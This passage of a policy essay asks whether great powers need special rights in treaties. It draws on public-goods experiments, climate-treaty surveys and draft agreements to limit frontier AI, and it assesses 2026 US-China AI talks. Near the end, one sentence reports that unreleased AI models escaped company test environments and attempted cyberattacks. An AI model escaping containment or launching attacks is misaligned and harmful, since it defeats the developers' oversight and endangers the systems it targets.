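| High-benefit member's earnings, no punishment | – | 42.0 |
| High-benefit member's earnings, with punishment | – | 52.4 |

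Without punishment, the results supported Olson. The high-benefit member contributed most of the total, and the ordinary members did better than those in equal groups. This fits the version of hegemonic stability theory in which the leading state provides an order that benefits others. However, the high-benefit members contributed 17 tokens on average, although they would have earned most by contributing all 20. They tended to give less after a round in which the others had given little. So a hegemon might cut its contribution to punish free-riders even when contributing in full is in its own interest.

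The advantage disappeared once members could punish each other. Ordinary members contributed 15.7 tokens in equal groups but only 9.3 in groups with a high-benefit member. After being fined, ordinary members who had contributed nothing raised their contributions only about half as much in these groups as in equal groups. One reason may be that high-benefit members punished with little regard for how much the target had contributed. Reuben and Riedl also suspect that ordinary members did not think they deserved punishment for failing to enrich somebody who already earned far more.

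That is close to the lawyers' argument that states resist enforcement they consider unfair. The experiment does not quite test privilege, because the high-benefit member had no extra rights or exemptions. Also, each version with punishment had only six groups, and the difference between the versions' total contributions, 47.2 and 37.1, could be due to chance. The difference in ordinary members' contributions is less likely to be due to chance.

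### Unequal power to punish

Great powers differ from other states in how much damage they can do as well as in what they can gain. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2009), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, gave one player in each group of four more power to punish than the other three. For example, each token the strong player spent might take six from the target, while each token a weak player spent took two. They compared four unequal arrangements with two equal ones.

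Nikiforakis and colleagues explain why either result was plausible. A strong player might keep order alone, so the others would not have to decide who should pay to punish a free-rider. But a strong player has less to fear from the rest and might free-ride, and the others might then follow. The strong player might also not bother to enforce anything.

Groups with unequal punishing power cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average power, and lost no more in the process. Strong players punished more and earned more than weak ones, but contributed about as much.

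Of the three experiments, this one gives the realists the most support, because it suggests that other members can tolerate an enforcer much stronger than themselves. It does not support exempting the enforcer, since the strong players also faced punishment, though weaker, and mostly kept to the same standard as everyone else. They were more like a great power that obeys the rules and does most of the enforcement than one that can veto any penalty against itself.

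People seem to have been more willing to accept a member with greater power to punish than one who, as in Reuben and Riedl's groups, had more to gain from their obedience. The two experiments differed in group size and other details, so this is only a guess.

None of the three experiments gave anyone a formal veto that others lacked, or an exemption in exchange for joining. A closer test would give one player a large share of the group's resources and a decent payoff for leaving. The others could then offer that player equal rules, a payment, an exemption or a veto, much as in the bargaining examples. This test would show how often people grant a privilege when they need the person asking for it, and whether they obey the rules afterwards.

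### What voters want from a treaty

Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, surveyed 8,500 adults in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied six features: the cost to households, how countries would share the costs, the number of countries taking part, their share of the world's emissions, who would monitor them, and the penalty for missing a target. This randomization let them estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose an agreement.

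Cost had the largest effect on support, followed closely by the number of participating countries. An agreement costing 1 percent of national income, about $107 a month for an average American household, was 10 percentage points less popular than one costing half as much. Going from 20 countries to 80 raised support by 9 points, nearly enough to make up for the doubled cost, and going from 20 to 160 raised it by 15. The effect of participation was larger among people who cared about climate change in general, which suggests they thought a wider agreement would work better. It was also almost twice as large among people who had matched other people's generosity in a small game about gift cards, so reciprocity probably played a part.

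The share of emissions covered had a smaller effect than the number of countries. This counts slightly against the realist expectation that a treaty among the few largest emitters is worth more than one among many small ones. But the survey varied the share only from 40 to 80 percent, while it varied the number of countries much more widely, from 20 to 160, so the two effects are hard to compare.

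The results on cost-sharing are the most useful for the question of exemptions. The least popular rule was that only rich countries should pay. Agreements that shared costs in proportion to current emissions had 5 to 7 points more support, and agreements under which rich countries paid more than poor ones had roughly the same advantage. People apparently objected to some countries paying nothing but mostly accepted unequal shares. That resembles Franck's position, and it may help explain why the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries was easier to accept than Kyoto's complete exemption of them. However, all the respondents lived in rich countries, so exempting poor ones would have left their own countries to pay, and they might have been more favorable to an exemption for their own country.

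Low sanctions raised support slightly, mainly in France and Germany, while medium sanctions reduced it by 2 points and high sanctions by 5. People also preferred monitoring by an independent commission to self-monitoring by governments. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan 2013) reports that good design turned majority rejection into majority support in three of the four countries and raised support in the United States from 29 to 47 percent.

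### Fair procedure or good results

Opinion researchers have also asked what makes people accept an international body's authority. Some expect procedure to matter most, such as who gets a say and whether officials are impartial, while others think people care about results. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, quote one politician criticising procedure and another criticising results. In 2010 the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called the G20, a club of large economies, "a self-appointed group". In 2018 President Duterte of the Philippines dismissed the United Nations because it had not prevented any war or massacre.

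Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested whether procedure and results affect how legitimate people think international organisations are. They randomly divided about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States into groups, and gave the groups different information about the Security Council, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations climate convention. Both procedure and results affected perceived legitimacy, and fairness mattered in each. The range of qualities that mattered was widest for the Fund, narrower for the Council and narrowest for the climate convention. Dellmuth and Tallberg's later analysis, which added four regional organisations, also found that both procedure and results mattered.

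Unequal voting rights do not explain that pattern. The Council and the Fund both give some members special control, yet people judged them differently, and the climate convention has no great-power veto. Dellmuth and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Tana Johnson (2011), who found that organisations seemed less legitimate when they gave major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

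So control privileges do appear to reduce public support for an institution, as the lawyers would expect. But results also matter, so an effective body with a veto could still be more popular than an equal one that does nothing. These surveys also measured beliefs, which are weak evidence of compliance. Many people think the Security Council is unfair, for example, but their governments stay in the UN.

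### Public opinion on AI treaties

Surveys on AI have mostly asked whether people want rules, without saying who would have to follow them. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that about three quarters wanted international laws on AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64 percent of 2,000 American adults thought companies should not develop superhuman AI until it was safe and controllable, or should never develop it.

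People who support AI rules in principle may disagree about the terms. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. About as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A treaty that exempted the United States would satisfy both wishes, but China would be unlikely to agree to it. An equal cap on training computation could allow China to catch up, so Americans' views on such a cap would show which wish was stronger.

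None of these questions covered whether China would accept the same limit, whether either country would have a veto, or whether states without frontier AI would have to give up building it. Researchers could vary these terms at random, as Bechtel and Scheve did for climate agreements. Surveys in second-tier states such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be especially useful, since an AI regime would need their cooperation over chips. The climate results suggest that wide participation would raise public support and that a complete exemption would lower it, but they may not carry over to AI, because a climate treaty does not require any state to fall behind a military rival.

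### Students, voters and governments

The obvious objection to all this evidence is that governments face different conditions from people in a laboratory. Kosfeld's players earned about €24 for two hours' work. They did not know whom they were playing against, could not leave their group and had no advisers. A player who turns down a few points out of annoyance loses little, whereas a government that rejects a flawed arms treaty may face an arms race. Reuben and Riedl also assigned the better position at random, so no player could claim to have earned it. Great powers usually claim to have earned theirs, as Stalin did at Yalta when he contrasted Albania with the countries that had won the war.

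Governments sometimes reason like these players. Kosfeld and colleagues mention a Dutch advisory council that told its government in 2006 not to stick too tightly to the Kyoto targets, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified the protocol. In 2001 Australia's environment minister doubted that Kyoto could succeed without the Americans. Both examples fit the finding that people hesitate to bind themselves while others stay free. They fit the realists' first step just as well, because a government may refuse to contribute to a regime it expects to fail.

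A better reply to the objection is that leaders need consent at home. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* notes that elected politicians may hold back money for a shared vaccine effort if they expect voters to object. Climate agreements need public support for decades, through changes of government. The American Senate's votes on the League of Nations and Kyoto show how domestic opposition can keep a great power out.

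But consent at home does not always favour equal rules. American officials in 1945 thought that the Senate would insist on a veto, while Japanese naval officers in the 1930s cited an unequal ratio as a reason to leave. Voters in a great power may want a privilege that voters elsewhere reject, and leaders would then have trouble persuading both to accept the same text. The argument is also weaker for governments that do not have to win elections. Neither Bechtel and Scheve nor Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed people in China or Russia, and even good data from there would not show how far public opinion limits what those governments can sign.

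## Draft agreements to limit AI and the privileges they contain

Researchers outside government have written the most detailed proposals for limiting frontier AI. Their drafts show what people who badly want an agreement think they must offer the United States and China, though not what either country would sign. The most detailed drafts offer the two countries special control over decisions, but none exempts either by name from a limit that binds everyone else.

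### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

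The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans every party from using more than 10^24 operations to train a model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The ban would immediately restrict developers, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model. Parties would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared buildings open to inspectors.

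An Executive Council governs the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It acts by consensus, sets policy and the budget, and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the system from day to day. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the head can tighten a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Only Council members fund the regular budget.

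Other parties have no vote. They can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the two Council members can amend the treaty without them. Amending the United Nations Charter, by contrast, requires ratification by two thirds of all members, including the five permanent ones. On the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power, an ordinary party to this treaty would score zero, compared with a tiny share for an elected member of the Security Council.

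All parties face inspection, but the United States and China are also inspectors. They receive all the technical body's information, interview AI researchers in other countries and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Formally, this is control without exemption, because the 10^24 limit binds American and Chinese companies too. Enforcement is less equal. Any party can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council must approve it by consensus. The Council also decides whether a party has broken the rules. No article makes a Council member abstain when its own conduct is in question, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Like the Security Council veto, this power comes close to exempting them from enforcement.

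The draft partly makes up for this by letting any party act alone. A state with credible evidence that another is building superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", from sabotage to military strikes, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. But few states could rely on that promise if they bombed an American or Chinese data centre.

Two other provisions could favour the strongest states. Sites that matter to national security may get lighter checks, with more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Any party could benefit, but countries with large military and intelligence data centres would benefit most. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty might suffer if others saw this as unfair. The technical body may also permit training that would otherwise be banned, for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Either Council member can block such a permit,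 but no other state can.

### The reasons for a council of two

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped. They conclude that the treaty needs both countries and must accommodate their strategic interests. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else through influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

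They also want a small Council so that it can change the rules quickly. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the treaty's research bans failed to slow that trend, a threshold left unchanged for three years would permit models as capable as those that needed 27 times as much computation when it was set. Two governments can agree faster than fifty, but they may not agree at all if they are rivals and each has a veto.

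These reasons justify giving both countries a say in every change, but they don't justify denying everyone else a vote. A rule that required the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the other parties would be slower but would protect both countries just as well. Scher and colleagues allow for adding Council members with "specific leverage over AI development". They say the Council emulates the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members and none of them has a veto.

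### A second-tier state that wants to train a model

Suppose South Korea has joined without a Council seat and wants to train a Korean-language model with 10^23 operations. That is a tenth of the banned level and about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek used. A thousand H100s could finish the training in a little over a day.

South Korea must first report the training run to the technical body and let its staff examine the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The run can use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then each give written approval, and either can refuse or demand changes. The draft does not require them to give reasons.

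An American company would need the same two approvals, including China's, for the same run. But the United States could respond to an unreasonable Chinese refusal with a refusal of its own, while South Korea would have no power to refuse anyone.

If one inspector says no, South Korea has several options, none of them good:

- It can change the run, or cut it to a tenth of the size so that it needs no approval.
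- It can ask for a special permit, which either Council member can veto.
- It can complain to the state that refused, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. After that the dispute goes to the Council, where the same state can block a ruling.
- It can leave after twelve months' notice. It must then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it remains open to Protective Actions.

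A state like South Korea could also cheat, because the treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. On the draft's assumptions, such a group would take two years to reach the banned level, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical for a violator, but it would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. That run would be illegal but hard to detect. The treaty therefore depends more on the goodwill of such states than its enforcement powers suggest, and refusing their harmless projects without explanation would probably erode that goodwill.

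Second-tier states would have much more leverage before signing the treaty than after. Two or three companies, including South Korean ones, dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Under the treaty, ASML could sell a machine to a factory in another member country only if both the United States and China agreed. Governments with such industries have good reason to demand a Council seat at the start, because they would lose the factories that give them leverage if they left later.

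But in one possible sequence Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China begin with declarations and information exchanges between themselves, then gradually bring in other countries. South Korea might then face terms the two had already settled, like the reluctant members in Gruber's account of European monetary union.

### Burdens that fall on the strongest state

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a different arrangement. In one of its three hypothetical futures, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build a superintelligence and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree on mostly one-way monitoring, in which China checks that American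 development is moving slowly. China might also get the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

In this scenario, the strongest country accepts the heaviest burden because it fears war more than inspection. Scher and Thiergart present the scenario as plausible but not as their main forecast, so it is not evidence that the United States would agree. But it illustrates why strength in AI may not give a country a good alternative to an agreement. Even with identical rules, most inspections would happen where most of the chips were, much as an equal limit of zero made the Soviet Union destroy more missiles than the United States.

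### Deterrence without votes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of a treaty council. Its central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks, then by striking data centres if necessary. The major powers would also keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

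This strategy gives no state a formal right that others lack. In practice, only states able to sabotage a large AI project have something like a veto over it. Unlike a seat reserved for a named state, this privilege would shift as capabilities shifted. But no state would have to justify using it, and a government could mistake permitted research for a bid for dominance.

### Votes in proportion to investment

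*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, is more explicit about American control. It proposes that a group of countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and stop others from racing them. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

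The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Another 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing" without their having to invest, and other members could buy the remaining 23 percent. With its majority, the United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes. Forethought argues that limiting other countries' influence to a few important matters makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and easier to run.

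Even this check depends on how the project counts votes, because companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only countries' shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone too. The proposal's summary guards against this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty text omits that condition.

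The plan would give the United States something close to an exemption from the limit on training, because it would largely control the project. Members, including the United States, could train models using more than 10^27 operations only with the project's approval. The limit would not bind the project itself, which would fund training runs several times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. To discourage an American takeover, half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

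China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as one. Forethought admits that the choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

### How Intelsat's privilege ended

This plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 percent, and a cap on new members' votes kept the US share from falling below 50.5 percent.

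Fourteen kinds of important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent of the vote. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

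The interim agreements also committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. These took effect in 1973, after the network had reached every continent in 1969. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and required the American company that managed the satellites to give up that role. In this rare case, a great power obtained special control, used it to set up a successful regime, and then gave up much of that control on schedule.

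The United States agreed because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and control over early choices, such as the type of satellite, and it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. The Europeans expected to be in a stronger position later, so they could accept a poor bargain for a few years.

The comparison with AI is weaker on both points. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance in AI is growing. The proposed AGI project would settle its permanent terms up to five years after building AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. By then the other founders might have little left to bargain with. Intelsat also worked without the Soviet Union, whose rival network stayed small, but a limit on frontier AI cannot work without China.

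### Proposals that offer no special rights

Finke recommends an agreement that would last five years at first. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to finish a frontier data centre.

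Finke reasons that governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will want to keep enough sovereignty to leave. Easy exit, which Finke offers to every signatory, reduces the need for a veto, as it did in the earlier treaties. But if the United States or China could resume large-scale training after four months, its rival would have to stay ready to do the same. Finke also mentions a variation in which a chosen subset of signatories could approve the next phase, which would bring back unequal control.

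In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) add that governments can limit the development and use of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Their case rests on common interest rather than special rights. If they are right, neither country needs a privilege to make joining worthwhile, and the realist claim that only privilege brings great powers in would be wrong for these two, though that would not settle what a third country would accept.

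Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust between the two countries. Applying the same brakes to both would be even-handed, but somebody would still have to decide whether a warning sign had appeared, and a veto over that decision would be very valuable.

| Proposal | Decides | Bound by the limits | Faces inspection | Pays | Special rights |
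|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, by consensus | All parties | All parties | Council members | Control for the two |
| Scher and Thiergart, one scenario | United States and China | Mainly the United States | Mainly the United States | Possibly the United States, by sharing benefits | None for the strongest state |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each power for itself | No treaty limit | Rivals, mainly through spying | Each state for itself | None on paper |
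| Forethought | United States alone on most matters | Members and countries in good standing | Those training above 10^27 operations | Founders and buyers of shares | Control for the United States, exemption for the joint project |
| Finke | The signatories together | All signatories | Not specified | Not specified | None, except in one variation |

### Would the privileges secure participation?

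The main drawback of Scher and colleagues' treaty for the United States is that the country would immediately lose its lead in AI. As in the bargaining examples, a veto over later rules would not reduce that immediate loss. Scher and colleagues do not expect a veto to do so, because they assume that leaders will sign only once they believe that continuing the race could kill everyone. A government that believed this would see the alternative to a treaty as terrible and might well accept equal terms.

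The veto could still matter to a government that wanted the halt but feared what might follow, such as a majority of other countries ordering it to shut down more of its data centres. It also protects the United States and China from each other, though a two-party treaty would do that without giving either a privilege. The draft is unequal because the two would also govern everyone else.

American control would probably make it harder to bring China into Forethought's plan. China would have to limit its own companies while buying a minority share in a project that its main rival could direct. If it refused, it would lose AI-related trade with the members, but it has AI companies and a growing chip industry of its own. Great powers in earlier treaties often insisted on equality with their main rivals, and China, one of the two countries the regime most needs, would not have it under this plan.

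Other states might join either regime because staying out would be worse. Scher and colleagues would deny chips to countries outside the treaty, which would be a serious threat to most of them. The threat is weaker against the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, because the countries making it depend on them for chipmaking machines, materials and memory. If these states joined unwillingly, the regime would still have to rely on them to report diverted chips and stop forbidden research.

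### Even-handed alternatives

Drafters could keep a strong role for the two leading powers while giving other states some power. The simplest change is to widen the Council, with seats for the main chip-producing countries and some elected members. Important decisions could require the support of both leading powers and most of the other members. This would spread sensitive information more widely and slow the Council down, but the technical body could still make emergency changes for 30 days.

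Changing what happens when the Council cannot agree might matter more than adding seats. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. A state therefore cannot block an inspection alone, although no member requested a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues modelled their surprise inspections on the convention's but reversed this rule. An AI treaty could keep the convention's rule, and could make a Council member abstain from any decision about its own compliance.

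Approving training runs involves a harder choice between stopping dangerous runs and allowing harmless ones. Suppose each inspector refuses 10 percent of harmless runs and 80 percent of dangerous ones, independently of the other. If either can block a run, as in the draft, they stop 96 percent of dangerous runs but also 19 percent of harmless ones. If both must refuse to block a run, the figures fall to 64 percent and 1 percent. When one mistake could be catastrophic, letting either inspector block a run is defensible. Requiring written reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals to a neutral technical panel could let many of the harmless runs proceed, with less risk than requiring both inspectors to refuse.

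Expiry dates could make a privilege easier to accept. Intelsat's history suggests that states will tolerate unequal control for a few years if they expect better terms later. An AI treaty could end the special rights on a fixed date unless most of the other parties renewed them, instead of just promising new talks. The limits on AI could continue after those rights ended. The treaty could also tie seats to a measurable share of the world's AI chips, so that a rising country would gain influence without having to leave or threaten the regime.

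Shared benefits could compensate states for giving up a technology they might have built. Forethought would divide half of the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing equally, and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion in profit, each would get about $260 million, plus about $500 million for each 1 percent of the world's population living there. That is a lot of money for a small state, but Japan or South Korea might also want models and computing power. Countries could also rely on a promise of later payment only if the payer still had reasons to keep it. Giving them secure access to computing power on their own territory from the start would make them less dependent on that promise, but inspectors would have more sites to watch.

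## How governments have behaved in talks on AI limits

No government has yet accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI, so neither the United States nor China has had to choose between accepting the same terms as other countries and staying out. Their conduct in 2026 still gives some idea of what each would ask for. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in September and November, while most other countries took part in slower, broader talks at the United Nations. Meanwhile, the United States continued to decide alone which countries could rent advanced chips to Chinese companies.

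### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed it again in September 2026 as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The visit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026).

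The United States and China each published their own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which match almost word for word. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI", because President Trump dislikes the usual name. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items.

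In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

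Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human control of military AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much weaker, because it would let a drone choose its own target during an operation a human had ordered.

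China's published account doesn't settle which version is right. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but doesn't mention weapons. Voice of America found that none of the written statements released after the talks included the military agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed more narrowly on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

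| Subject | American position | Chinese position | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Yes, in separate statements |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Yes, in separate statements |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Not in its September list or its account of Shenzhen | Only in Bessent's prepared speech |
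| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders had agreed | Xi spoke of human control of AI in general | No |
| Limits on training or chips | None | None | No |

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September measures as confidence-building, voluntary steps that help rivals see what the other is doing. They are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Formally, they treat the two countries identically. That is weak evidence for the even-handed view, since a hotline is a very small commitment and there was nothing from which either government could have been exempted.

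No third country took part when Trump and Xi discussed AI, although Japan and South Korea belong to APEC. The Netherlands is not a member.

### Parity or a lasting disadvantage

Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI in Biden's National Security Council, thinks the United States and China are a long way from a real limit on AI. He made the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* during Xi's September visit. He argues that past two-party agreements on strategic weapons came about either when the rivals were already at overall parity or when one had concluded that it could not win and preferred to lock in a lasting disadvantage. He thinks neither condition holds now, because he estimates that American AI companies are six months to a year ahead and China still believes it can overtake them. He advises the United States to extend its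 lead until China gives up hope of catching up, and then to offer a deal that preserves the lead.

Most of McGuire's evidence comes from the Cold War. Several nuclear treaties set equal ceilings. SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement, froze missile numbers in 1972, when the Soviet Union had more missiles, but didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. His main example of a state accepting a disadvantage is the Soviet Union in the INF Treaty, which didn't limit missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. McGuire argues that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted this because he had decided his country could not afford the arms race.

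The Baruch Plan fits this pattern too, since a country that was behind refused to stop while its rival kept the bomb. But McGuire defines parity loosely. If one side's extra missiles can offset the other's extra warheads, almost any treaty that two rivals signed will look like a treaty between equals. The 1963 test ban is harder to fit, because the United States then had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. McGuire counts the ban as equal because both countries had already tested a great deal and could continue underground. The ban shows that unequal rivals can agree on a partial limit that lets their arms race continue. Such rivals might likewise be able to agree to ban particular uses of AI well before they could agree to cap training.

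A state that accepts a lasting disadvantage may also abandon the agreement later. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 but gave notice twelve years later that it would leave the treaty, and the INF Treaty collapsed once Russia had recovered. McGuire's strategy might therefore produce an agreement that China would leave as soon as its prospects improved.

He also assumes that both governments care more about leading in AI than about its dangers, which may be true but could change. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in the autumn of 2026, after unreleased models had escaped from company test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A government that came to share their fear would see racing as the worse option and might accept a limit even if that meant giving up the lead.

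In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) doubt that China would ever accept a deal to slow development if it left China permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual agreement. McGuire also relies on pressure, but he hopes it will make China accept inferiority, which Salib and Goldstein think China will refuse to do.

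The form of a limit decides whether it keeps China second. Suppose American systems score 100 on some scale of capability, Chinese systems score 90, and both gain 20 points a year. The American lead is then 10 points, or six months. Three rules would treat the two countries identically:

- **A freeze** would keep the gap at 10 points for as long as it lasted.
- **A ceiling of 110** would let the United States reach the limit in six months and China in a year. After that they would be level.
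- **A speed limit of 5 points a year** would keep the gap at 10 points, but China would need two years instead of six months to reach today's American level.

The United States would probably prefer the speed limit and China the ceiling, and each could call its preference even-handed. A ceiling of 150 would be a compromise, because the United States would keep its lead for three years and then lose it. Slowing only the United States until China caught up would also produce parity, but it would privilege the weaker side.

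### Equal to each other, above everyone else

If McGuire and Salib are right about what the two countries want, each will demand at least equality with the other, but neither demand would require equality for other countries. The United States and China could accept identical limits and still agree that only they should run the inspections or approve other countries' training, much as the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute provides.

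Some American and Chinese conduct suggests that the two governments see themselves as having a special role as great powers. Lonergan quotes Bessent describing the incident channel as a matter between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". In his November speech, Bessent spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", which is close to Hedley Bull's idea that great powers have special duties. According to Xinhua, Xi described how "two major countries" should get along on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity. The September list also includes an agreement that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, although both countries making the demand have them.

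The clearest example is the United States, which has restricted what other countries do with AI chips while rejecting rules that might restrict American companies. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries' data centres. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes this as a move to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access. Three days later Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, as IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports. The United States needed no formal privilege to do this, because the chips are largely designed there.

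The evidence that China seeks great-power privilege in AI rules is weaker. China has a veto in the Security Council and shows no sign of giving it up, but in public it has asked for wider participation in AI rules, not for special rights over them. Two-party talks are also an obvious first step for any two rivals, whatever they think of other countries.

Neither the United States nor China has asked for an exemption from a limit on AI. Trump objected to regulation in general, which would include rules binding China. His objection might also soften, as the first President Bush's demand to keep 2 percent of American chemical weapons did. A year of preliminary talks can't show whether privilege is necessary. To learn that, we would need to see a government accept or reject a serious offer of an equal limit with inspections.

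### The United Nations, Shanghai and Geneva

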